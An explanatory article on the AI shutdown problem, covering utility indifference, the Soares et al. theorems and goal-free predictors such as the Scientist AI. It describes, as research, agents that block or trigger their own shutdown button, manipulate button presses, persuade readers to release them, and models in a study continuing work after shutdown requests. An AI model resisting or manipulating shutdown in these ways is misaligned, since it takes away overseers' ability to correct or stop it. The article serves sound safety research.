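# Utility indifference and goal-free predictors: two ways to remove an AI's motive to resist shutdown

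## Why an agent with a goal interferes with its off switch

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. It is one part of corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates correction by its developers or helps them correct it, for example by keeping the means of correction in working order.

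Off switches already work on most machines. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could turn it off and has no way of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. The problem arises with agents that know about the switch, can affect it and have a goal, because most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This applies even to an agent that has no fear of death. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for achieving almost any other.

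Researchers have proposed two ways to remove this motive. Utility indifference leaves the agent its goals but adjusts them so that it has no preference about whether its off switch is pressed. The alternative is a predictor that answers questions with probabilities and has no goals to protect. Both are easiest to understand through the theory of choice that explains the motive.

### Expected utility

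A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Outcomes are seldom certain, so the agent also needs probabilities, and these can depend on what it does. The conditional probability P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent takes action a. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

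EU(a) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

An expected utility maximizer takes the action for which this number is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The decision depends on the size of the utilities as well as their order. If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the walker should leave it at home.

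An agent's choices stay the same if we add the same constant to every outcome's number or multiply every number by the same positive constant. Adding a constant to only some of the numbers can change its choices, which is how the problem with shutdown buttons begins. The shutdown case also differs from the umbrella case because the agent may well be able to change the probability that someone presses the button, whereas the walker cannot change the weather.

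### A three-step model of shutdown

The standard formal treatment comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford. Their model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a1.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, from which it learns which of these happened.
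3. The agent takes a final action, a2.

The agent assigns a probability to each observation that might follow each first action, and a utility U(a1, o, a2) to each whole sequence. It then plans backwards, working out the best final action for every combination of first action and observation. It chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will later take those best final actions. Any interference with the button happens in the first step, when the agent can foresee both branches and can still make one more likely than the other.

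The programmers start from two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down their goals, and they want a shutdown button because they don't fully trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given but admit that this is unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it halted its heavy machinery at once, but taking everything apart first could require parts of the agent to keep running for days. The entry on the *shutdown problem* at LessWrong, an online forum for work on AI safety, adds that a good U_S must rule out a hidden copy that pursues the old goals after the original stops.

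The task is then to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function U. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for it:

1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself, or to bring about the press in some other way.
4. U must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
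5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N.

They knew of no utility function that met all five. The fourth and fifth are in tension, since making sure that every new subsystem obeys the button takes time and effort that the agent could otherwise spend maximizing U_N, and the list doesn't specify how much to devote to it. Their informal account of corrigibility also expects the agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault, which the list doesn't require.

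### Why switching from one goal to the other fails

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to set U equal to U_N if the programmers don't press the button and U_S if they do. This meets the first requirement, because an agent that sees the button pressed maximizes only U_S, and so shuts down.

The failure comes one step earlier, while the agent can still affect whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects 100 units of utility if nobody presses the button and 20 if somebody does, and it assigns a probability of one half to a press. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Suppose it can also block the button completely, but doing so reduces its utility by 10 units. Its expected utility is then 100 − 10 = 90, so it blocks the button. It would do so for any reduction of less than 40 units. Neither U_N nor U_S rewards blocking the button or survival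 as such. The agent blocks the button because it expects more utility without a press and can prevent one.

Let v be the agent's payoff if the button is not pressed, c its payoff if the button is pressed, and p the probability of a press. Blocking the button outright is worthwhile for the agent whenever p × (v − c) exceeds the payoff it gives up to do so. The motive therefore grows with the probability of a press. Programmers are more likely to press the button when they have noticed something wrong, so the agent gains most from blocking it then.

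Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper covers actions that only make a press less likely. Such an action lowers the payoff without a press by some amount χ, and raises the probability of no press by some amount δ. The agent loses χ in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway, and gains an extra chance δ of collecting the reduced normal payoff in place of the shutdown payoff. The gain outweighs the loss whenever the shutdown payoff lies below the threshold

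ζ = (reduced normal payoff) − χ × (probability of no press by default) / δ

In the example this comes to 90 − 10 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 80. A shutdown payoff of 20 is far below it.

Raising the shutdown payoff too far gives the agent a motive to cause its own shutdown. If the two numbers are reversed, the agent expects 20 without a press and 100 with one. Doing nothing is again worth 60, but pressing its own button is worth 90, because doing so takes 10 off the payoff. Theorem 2 generalizes this result by showing that if the shutdown payoff is high enough, the agent will give up some utility to bring the press about. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous. An agent that cannot reach the button might do something deliberately harmful so that its programmers press it.

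A safe range lies between the two failures. If the normal payoff is 100, the default chance of a press is one half and either kind of interference reduces the payoff by 10, the agent leaves the button alone as long as the shutdown payoff is between 80 and 120. If interference reduces the payoff by only 1, the range narrows to between 98 and 102. A capable agent may lose almost nothing by interfering, so the two payoffs must match exactly. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an essay that retells the 2015 results as casino games, makes the same point with a red box and a blue box that each hold $100. A coin toss decides which box the player gets. If the casino offers a 75% chance of the red box in return for cutting the blue one to $90, the player should refuse, because the deal lowers the game's expected value from $100 to $97.50. When the prizes are equal, the player has no reason to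 pay for better odds. The essay stresses that the same reasoning applies to any event that affects what a maximizer can get, not just shutdown.

In the simplest version of their model, Soares and colleagues use a fixed shutdown payoff, equal to the most that U_N offers if the button isn't pressed. In a longer-running agent, the two values would not stay equal. If an agent that starts out indifferent then wins the lottery, it has more to gain from continuing and so has a motive to prevent shutdown again. If it suffers a loss instead, it has a motive to cause the button press. The shutdown payoff therefore has to change with the agent's prospects, and the compensation term in utility indifference makes that adjustment.

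Soares and colleagues reject another fix, which is to keep the unequal payoffs and add penalties for tampering with the button or deceiving the programmers. A penalty covers only the interference that the programmers managed to define, so the agent still gains by finding a form they missed. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Thornley similarly worries that if developers trained an agent to dislike manipulating its button, present methods would give them little confidence that the dislike was both general enough and strong enough.

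### How far the argument reaches

The 2015 theorems assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. Thornley obtains similar results for a wider class of agents, whose preferences need only satisfy weaker conditions such as transitivity (an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. It reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers what happens after one.

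This leaves open whether a useful agent must have such a preference, but a second theorem suggests that it usually will. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of options, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and whether the button is pressed often determines which it gets. A third theorem adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to manipulate the button later.

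In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) reaches the broader negative result that, across a certain class of environments, no single reward function satisfies all five of the 2015 requirements. Nayebi instead proposes separate utilities in a strict ranking, with deference to humans at the top and the task at the bottom. The negative result depends in part on the environments including an action that lets the agent rewrite its own reward to be more than twice the most it could otherwise get.

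Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the step from having a goal to resisting shutdown needs further assumptions about what the agent wants and believes, at least when it is used to support fears of an existential catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, and respect for human preferences may be among them. An urgent shutdown request also gives the agent reason to think that carrying on will end badly, so it may then prefer to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

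The disagreement is about how wrong U_N might be. The programmers want the button in case they made a mistake in U_N, and that mistake may affect how much the agent respects their wishes. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that seeks to maximize people's "internal satisfaction" and is unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Thorstad replies that an agent can be imperfectly aligned without being so misaligned that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The theorems don't settle this, because they show that a maximizer interferes if the two branches differ in value and interfering sacrifices little enough utility, but not how often real systems will be in that position.

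Evidence from current models is mixed. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven recent models a tool for checking whether a request was genuine. The models mostly complied. Rates of failure to stop ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across the three sets of tasks, and the highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine and cited unfinished work, as the theory predicts. On the command-line tasks, however, the most common stated reason was doubt about the request itself, and a model's stated reason need not be the cause of its behaviour.

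### Two ways to remove the motive

In the example, the agent blocks its button because 100 is more than 20. Utility indifference removes that gap by raising or lowering the value of the branch with the press until it equals the value of the branch without one. The agent's other preferences don't change, so it still wants everything that U_N rewards, but it is now indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

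A predictor takes a question and returns a probability, and it has no such pair of payoffs to equalize. The most developed proposal is the Scientist AI of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how probable a statement y is in a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a starting distribution on the data. The paper calls the predictor "disinterested" because its training is meant to give it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

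The proposal for goal-free predictors rests on a distinction between predicting what agents do and being an agent. If someone described the agent with payoffs of 100 and 20 units to such a predictor and asked whether the agent would block its button, a good predictor would predict that it very probably would. The predictor would use the two payoffs as facts about the agent, and neither would be a payoff to the predictor. People dispute whether training can produce such a system and what exactly it means for a system to have no goals.

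Utility indifference removes an agent's preference about one event, while a goal-free predictor is supposed to have no preferences about any outcome. An agent made indifferent to one event after another would eventually have no preferences left, which raises the question of whether a goal-free predictor is just an agent made indifferent to everything.

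## How utility indifference works

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed the method in *Utility indifference* (2010). He starts from an AI whose goals its makers don't fully understand. They surround it with explosives, and someone holds the detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign that it is turning against them. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it did anything suspicious. Suppose instead that the AI keeps all its goals but doesn't care whether the explosives go off. Seizing the detonator would then gain it nothing and might go wrong. If the AI turned against its makers, it would probably skip that step, and the person could still blow it up.

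Armstrong wanted a correction that would produce this indifference even if the AI's utility function were too complicated for people to follow. The makers need access to the function and a precise definition of one physical event, but they don't need to understand what the function rewards. A more direct method would be to give the AI's destruction the same utility as a successful defection, but the makers would have to know how much utility the AI assigns to defection, and if they knew that, they would simply lower it.

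Armstrong calls this event X. If X = 1, the explosives go off, and if X = 0, they don't. A later paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), moves the event to the wire of an off button. When someone presses the button, a random event either lets the signal through the wire or blocks it. The AI's makers can make blocking extremely unlikely, so that the button almost always works, and then adjust the utility function so that the AI values both outcomes equally.

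### Correcting utility one history at a time

In the 2010 report, a world is a complete course of events, both before and after X, and the original utility function u gives each world a number. The construction first groups the worlds in which X takes place by their history. Two worlds belong to the same group E if they are identical up to X. Each group then splits into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0. Let U(E1) and U(E0) be the probability-weighted averages of u over the two halves. The corrected utility function v is

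- v(w) = u(w) if X never takes place in world w
- v(w) = u(w) if w is in E0
- v(w) = u(w) − U(E1) + U(E0) if w is in E1

The utility function v is indifferent between E1 and E0 because it has the same average over both. The average of u over E1 is U(E1), so the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). The average of v over E0 is also U(E0), because v and u are the same there.

If, after some history, the AI expects 100 units of utility when the signal fails and 20 when it gets through, the correction adds 80 to every world in E1. If E1 consists of two equally likely worlds worth 10 and 30, they become worth 90 and 110. Their average is now 100, and the AI still prefers the second to the first by 20 units. If the AI instead suffers a loss and expects only 30 when the signal fails, but still 20 when it gets through, the correction is 10. Because each history has its own correction,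 the two outcomes keep the same expected utility when the AI's prospects change, which a fixed shutdown payoff would not ensure.

The AI must also stay indifferent as it learns more before X takes place. Anything it can learn by then is part of the history that the two halves of a group share. New information can therefore rule out a whole group, but it cannot rule out E1 and leave E0. The remaining groups are still balanced, so a v maximizer makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability that X = 1.

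*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, gives an example of what happens if the correction ignores history. An AI thinks it equally likely that it does or doesn't have a backup copy. Every outcome is worth 2 to it except being destroyed in an explosion without a backup, which is worth 0. The worlds with an explosion average 1 and the others average 2, so a single correction adds 1 to every world with an explosion. An explosion is then worth 3 with a backup and 1 without. If the AI discovers that it has no backup, it wants to stop the explosion, because an explosion is worth 1 and no explosion is worth 2. Separate corrections of 0 for the history with a backup and 2 for the history without one would have kept it indifferent.

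Armstrong doubted that people could sort all possible worlds into these groups, and thought it could be dangerous to leave the job to the AI. The AI can start with coarse groups and divide them later. If X has the same probability after every history, the two halves of a coarse group have equal averages too, and dividing the group doesn't invalidate earlier calculations. People with a simplified version of the AI's utility function could use the same fact to check that the correction was still in place. An AI that redesigns itself is harder to check. Armstrong expected it to keep the correction unless it had some special reason to drop it, such as a rival that threatened to blow up any AI with such a utility function. But it might also raise the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens, which the correction doesn't affect.

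### Why X should be a quantum measurement

Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement as X, for two reasons. The first is that its probability stays constant. A coin toss may seem random only because the observer knows too little about it, so a capable AI might work out how the coin will land.

The second reason is a possible division by zero. To calculate U(E0), the AI adds up probability times utility over the worlds in E0 and divides the total by the probability of E0. If the AI becomes certain before the event that X = 0 is impossible, both the total and the probability are zero. The correction for the worlds in E1 is then undefined, even though only those worlds can still happen. Armstrong warns that this could cause errors, depending on how the programmers implemented the calculation. A quantum measurement keeps the probability of X = 0 above zero, and a coin toss in a chaotic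 environment is the second-best choice.

The makers therefore have to leave a small chance that the button fails. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong says they could set this chance to zero, but that doing so might interfere with the AI's reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The problem recurs in *Human Control* (2023), where Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces an agent that shuts down when told to if four conditions hold. One is that every possible instruction has a probability above zero, whatever the agent does.

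### The version with two utility functions

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to their three-step model of shutdown. The 2010 report has a single utility function, but here there are two to combine, the normal utility U_N and the shutdown utility U_S. The event is now the press itself, and the combined utility function is

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o shows no press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o shows a press

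The compensation term f depends on the agent's first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first expectation is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to get from U_S after a press, which removes its reason to cause one.

The agent can calculate f without circularity, even though the expectations in its definition depend on the agent's final action, which depends on U, which contains f. Because f depends only on the first action, it is a fixed number by the time the agent chooses its final action, and it adds the same amount to every option. The agent can therefore work out its best response to a press from U_S alone and then use the result to calculate f.

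The agent in the running example expects 100 without a press and 20 with one, so f is 100 − 20 = 80. At a press probability of one half, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (20 + 80) = 100. For any other probability p it is

(1 − p) × 100 + p × (20 + 80) = 100

Without compensation, this agent would give up 10 units to block the button. With compensation, blocking is still worth 90 but doing nothing is worth 100, so the agent leaves the button alone. Giving up 10 units to make a press more likely is also worth only 90, because the payoff without a press falls to 90 and the compensation falls with it, to 70. Even interference that uses up a single unit is worth only 99, so the agent declines. An action that made a press certain would bring back the zero-probability problem, because there would be no worlds without a press to calculate the compensation from.

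The model has only one decision before the button press. Soares and colleagues note that in a setting with more decisions, f would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on the method, adds that the programmers must build these changing values into the utility function from the start. Otherwise the agent will disapprove of its later versions, which will use a different value of f.

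### What the correction guarantees

Three theorems in the 2015 paper describe how the corrected agent behaves.

By Theorem 3, an agent that sees the button pressed chooses its final action exactly as a U_S maximizer would, because U then equals U_S plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the choice. If U_S rewards shutting down, the agent shuts down.

Theorem 4 is about the first action. Let v_N(a1) stand for E[U_N | no press; a1], the normal utility that the agent expects if it takes action a1 and no press follows. The theorem says that the agent always prefers the first action with the higher v_N. If there is no press, its expected utility is v_N(a1) by definition. If there is a press, its expected utility is

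E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)
= E[U_S | press; a1] + v_N(a1) − E[U_S | press; a1]
= v_N(a1)

Both branches are worth v_N(a1), so any weighted average of them is too, and the probability of a press drops out.

The agent will therefore not give up any normal utility to raise, lower or preserve the probability of a press. Suppose its best plan yields 101 units of normal utility and jams the button as a side effect, while the next best yields 100 and leaves the button working. The agent picks the first plan, even though it gains nothing from jamming the button. Theorem 6 of the paper applies the same reasoning to actions that destroy the agent's ability to shut down.

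Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of belief. When choosing its first action, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer that believes the button will not be pressed. Such a maximizer would choose the action with the highest expected U_N in worlds without a press, which is the action with the highest v_N. If the button is not pressed, the agent also chooses its final action as a U_N maximizer. Carey and Everitt describe the first choice in the same way, as "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur".

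Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a shutdown button. The theorems guarantee the first, that the agent shuts down after a press, and the fifth, that it maximizes U_N otherwise, on a suitable reading of "otherwise". They only partly guarantee the second and third, which forbid incentives to prevent or cause a press. Theorem 4 shows that the agent won't accept a loss to change the probability of a press, but an agent can still gain by arranging for the press to come in some circumstances and not in others.

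### Indifference as disbelief

The agent in Theorem 5 makes the choices that an uncorrected agent would make if it were sure that no press was coming, but without holding that false belief. Its estimate of the probability of a press can be accurate, and it is ready to respond when one comes.

A participant in *AI indifference through utility manipulation* found that the makers could get the same behaviour by changing the AI's probabilities instead of its utility function. They would set the prior probability of every world with X = 1 to zero and scale up the probabilities of the worlds with X = 0 so that they sum to 1. Armstrong agreed that the effect was the same but preferred to change the utilities. A very capable AI could deduce that people had tampered with its beliefs and why, and since it would still prefer X = 0, it might try to undo the change. If X = 1 happened and the AI survived,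 it would know that it had seen something impossible. The 2015 paper adds that "the button will never be pushed" is a hard belief to define, and that giving false beliefs to a superintelligent system could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove an exact version of the equivalence and illustrate it with a bet on a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that is unsure about the coin but gets a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because the bet cannot affect what it receives in that case. In general, suppose an agent receives a constant c if event Z happens and its ordinary reward R if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

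P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z]

If the agent cannot change the probability of Z, the first term is fixed and the second is a fixed multiple of the utility the agent would expect if it thought Z impossible. The agent therefore maximizes the sum by behaving as it would if it thought Z impossible.

This proof works only for events that Armstrong and O'Rourke call unriggable, meaning that the agent can't change their probability. If the agent could change the probability of Z, it would try to cause Z whenever c was more than the payoff it expected otherwise, and to prevent Z whenever c was less. A capable agent can often influence whether people press its shutdown button. In the 2015 construction, the payoff after a press depends on the payoff without one instead of being a constant, so Theorem 5 holds even if the agent can affect the press.

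The AI's behavior depends on which worlds' utility the makers adjust. If they adjust the utility of worlds where the signal gets through to match that of worlds where it fails, the AI acts as if the signal always fails. If they instead adjusted the utility of worlds where the signal fails, the AI would act as if shutdown always worked.

Soares and colleagues point out that acting on a disbelief that is nearly always wrong leads agents to take bad gambles. Armstrong gives another example, in which an agent's goals are due to change. The agent can raise its current utility by acting now, or raise it more by waiting, but its goals will change in the meantime. It plans as if they won't, so it waits. When the better opportunity arrives, the agent no longer wants to take it, so it gains nothing by its original standard.

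An agent that disbelieves in one safeguard also still has reason to guard against the others. The same participant argued that the AI in the detonator story would still avoid alarming the person in the room, who might call the power plant or press some other button. It would seem cooperative until it could survive every countermeasure it did believe in, so ignoring the explosives would make little difference to the outcome. Armstrong conceded that the difference might be small, but thought the AI might neutralize the other safeguards first, which would give people some time.

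### Compensation by history and by action

The 2010 version compares cases that have the same history until X and differ only from then on. In the 2015 version, f depends only on the agent's first action, so it averages over everything that might happen between that action and the press.

An objection in the LessWrong discussion shows why this matters. Suppose an agent can buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of gaining 99 units and a 99% chance of losing 1. On average, the ticket is worth 0, the same as not playing. But suppose the agent also arranges to die if the ticket loses, so that it survives only if it wins. If the correction makes death as good as the average world in which the agent survives, the whole plan is worth 99.

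Armstrong replied that the 2010 version doesn't allow this. The agent can only set off the detonator, and X then determines whether it dies. By that time the ticket has lost whether the agent dies or survives, so dying is worth the same as surviving with a losing ticket, which is −1. The plan is worth 0, so the agent gains nothing by it. The objector accepted this.

Compensation by action gives the objector's original result. If the agent arranges for someone to press its button whenever the ticket loses, the button goes unpressed only when the ticket wins, so the bonus in f is 99 even after a loss. Soares and colleagues use an example with a coin toss and a mechanical arm to make the same point about their own formula, and they call this behaviour "managing the news".

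The 2010 approach avoids this by comparing something that the programmers care about less. *Indifference utility functions*, a later note on the Alignment Forum, gives a formula for an agent that is to change from utility u to utility v when someone presses a button. The compensation is

C = E[u | press, change fails] − E[v | press, change succeeds]

Both expectations assume a press, so the agent is indifferent to whether the change succeeds once someone has pressed the button. It can still care whether anyone presses it. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* observes that a world in which people try to change an AI and fail is odd. They will be alarmed by the improbable failure and will try again or try to shut the AI down. If the agent expects 100 units of utility without a press but only 95 after a failed one, the compensation brings a successful change up to 95,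 and the agent still gains 5 units by preventing the press. Programmers would prefer an agent that was indifferent to which goal people choose for it, but that comparison lets it exploit the lottery.

### Three aims

"Indifference" covers several aims, which Armstrong and O'Rourke separate with the example of a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. A human checks the ID of one person in a hundred and corrects any mistake. The robot loses 1 point for each correction and 1 point each time it asks for ID itself. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

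Half the visitors are old enough, and visitors look their true age group two times in three. The robot would earn about 0.50 points per visitor if it handed out wristbands by appearance and then served whoever had one. It gives everyone a wristband instead, because that earns 0.99. It can sell more drinks this way, and the human catches only one mistake per 200 visitors.

One aim is to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event. Armstrong and O'Rourke's first solution makes the bar reward depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't change this by handing out more wristbands, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. This wouldn't suit a shutdown button, because people want the agent to respond to the actual press, not a hypothetical one.

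Effective disbelief is a second aim, and it is useful in itself in this example. The designers can make the robot's rewards count only when the human checks the visitor's ID. The robot cannot influence the random check, so it behaves as if the human checked everyone and stops giving wristbands to people it thinks are too young.

The remaining aim is a seamless change from one reward to another. The agent should pursue the old reward R wholeheartedly until the change, making long-term plans as if it would keep R forever, and pursue the new reward R′ afterwards. To achieve this, the agent receives a one-off corrective reward just after the change:

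C = (the most it could still expect under R) − (what it now expects under R′)

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent behaves optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it. If the robot changes from the door reward to the bar reward, the correction cancels everything the robot could gain at the bar from extra wristbands. So the robot sorts people by appearance at the door and later serves anyone with a wristband. One weakness is that the agent has no reason to protect the correction, since it would neither gain nor lose by deleting it.

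A shutdown button needs the first and third of these. The agent's goal should depend on the press without giving the agent a reason to interfere, and it should change smoothly from U_N to U_S. The 2015 construction is meant to achieve both through the second, by compensating the agent so that it acts as if no press will come. Armstrong (2017) notes in *Indifference and compensatory rewards* that all the indifference results fit this pattern of corrective rewards, each equal to the difference between two expected values.

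The 2015 paper also applies the method to an AI that only answers questions. Such an AI might choose its answers to influence the people who read them, for example by persuading someone to release it. Armstrong proposes to pass every answer through a random process with a tiny chance of erasing it, and to correct the AI's utility so that worlds where people read the answer are worth the same as worlds where the answer is erased. The AI would then answer as if nobody would read its answers. It would still have goals, but it could not expect to advance them by influencing its readers.

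## What it means for a predictor to have no goals

Unlike Armstrong, designers of goal-free predictors want a system that pursues no goals. Some people take this to mean a system that ranks no outcome above any other. Others mean one that values only giving the right output for each input, or one whose training never rewarded it for the effects of its answers.

Suppose an engineer asks a system how likely a dam is to fail within a year. A system that wanted the dam rebuilt might overstate the risk, and one that wanted to please the dam's owner might understate it. All three definitions exclude such motives, but not all of them give the engineer a reason to expect an accurate answer.

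### A utility function that ranks nothing

A constant utility function gives every outcome the same number, k. Because the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, the expected utility of any action is also k:

EU(a) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × k = k

The agent that blocked its shutdown button to get 100 instead of 20 would now get k whether or not anyone pressed the button, so it would have no reason to block it, even if blocking had no downside.

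An agent with a constant utility function would also have no reason to answer the engineer accurately. Answering 1%, answering 99% and staying silent all have the same utility, k. Because every action ties for the highest expected utility, the agent could do anything and still be maximizing. A constant utility function removes the motive to interfere, but it doesn't explain why the system predicts well.

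Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, apply a similar idea to trained systems. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier is not if its training only rewards it for putting high probability on what the data contain. If the designers give one class double weight, however, the classifier does have a preference. For example, if half the pictures show cats and the classifier has no other information, the best probability for it to give "cat" is 50% under ordinary scoring, but two thirds if every cat counts twice. This is a much weaker kind of preference than an agent's preference for an unpressed button, since the classifier has no plan to bring about more cats.

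Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, which are the range of actions open to a system. All three come in degrees. The researchers work at LawZero, which wants to build a system with a great deal of intelligence, limited affordances and very little goal-directedness. Bengio founded the organisation, which is based in Montreal, in June 2025, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial philanthropic funding at $40 million.

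### Valuing only the output

The LessWrong post *FAQ* defines a looser property called goal agnosticism. A goal-agnostic system can maximize a utility function, but the function gives value only to producing certain outputs for certain inputs. The system already controls its own outputs completely, so it doesn't need power, resources or continued operation to get what it values. When asked about the dam, such a system could value giving the best-supported probability while having no preference about whether the dam fails.

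The definition has two conditions. First, nobody can correctly describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it has whatever its input. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction. "Negligible" here means closer to the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash than to 0.1%.

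An imaginary machine shows why the definition needs the second condition. It contains InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which tries to produce the worst possible outcomes, and a switch selects which one runs. The machine meets the first condition because what it pursues depends on the switch, so it has no unconditional preferences about the world. But if someone switches it to DevilBot, DevilBot will probably stop them from switching it back.

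The author compares a large language model to a box whose switch has 10^500 positions, each standing for a different input text. Only one position selects DevilBot, so a random choice would almost certainly miss it, but people choose their inputs deliberately. The definition of goal agnosticism doesn't require the dangerous position to be hard to find on purpose, and the author accepts that it doesn't prevent misuse. A predictor trained to imitate one particular person would not be goal agnostic, because people have preferences about the world and a perfect imitation would act on them.

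The argument that ordinary prediction produces goal agnosticism relies on variety in the training data. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess players and players of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse, and training weakens the preference in that context. The preference survives only where the model is predicting antichess. As the data include more games, people and computer programs, fewer preferences could improve the predictions in every context. The argument is plausible for preferences that cause errors during training, but weaker for a preference that doesn't affect predictions until after training.

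The author also distinguishes being goal agnostic from wanting to be goal agnostic. A system that performs Bayesian inference just updates probabilities on evidence, while one that wants to perform it might gather computers to do as much of it as possible. Similarly, a system that wanted to be goal agnostic would have a goal and could take steps to protect it.

A commenter asked how anyone could observe the difference if both systems answered every question identically. The author replied that a system that behaves in a goal-agnostic way in all circumstances is goal agnostic, however it manages this. The systems differ only if one ever acts in the world to serve its supposed wish. The author admitted that this makes the distinction a matter of definition. It also means that ordinary testing cannot establish goal agnosticism, because testers see only some circumstances.

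A system with good intentions is not goal agnostic either. If it refused to experiment on people even when asked to, it would have a preference about what happens to people. Whether a system is goal agnostic can also depend on what counts as the system. A thermostat whose temperature anyone can set is goal agnostic in an uninteresting way, but a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not.

### Having no stake in the effects of an answer

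In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a disinterested predictor mainly by what determines its answers. Its answer to the engineer about the dam should depend on the data, the starting probabilities and the kind of model, and not on the effects of telling her. They call such answers honest, meaning calibrated and non-strategic. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor or the predictor has too little computing power.

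Unlike a constant utility function, this definition sets a target for the answers. It also calls for different evidence than goal agnosticism does, because goal agnosticism describes a system's behaviour, while disinterest depends largely on how developers train the system. A disinterested predictor can know a great deal about consequences, including how the dam's owner will react to an answer of 30%, as long as training never favoured an answer because of that reaction.

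Bengio and colleagues think that two common training methods give current systems goals. Models that learn to continue human text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. The Scientist AI design tries to avoid both.

### The Scientist AI predictor

The design starts by rewriting the data, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, outputs of computations that someone has run, and proven statements become factual observations. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. One example in the paper is a 2025 claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the society made this claim, whether or not the claim itself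 is true.

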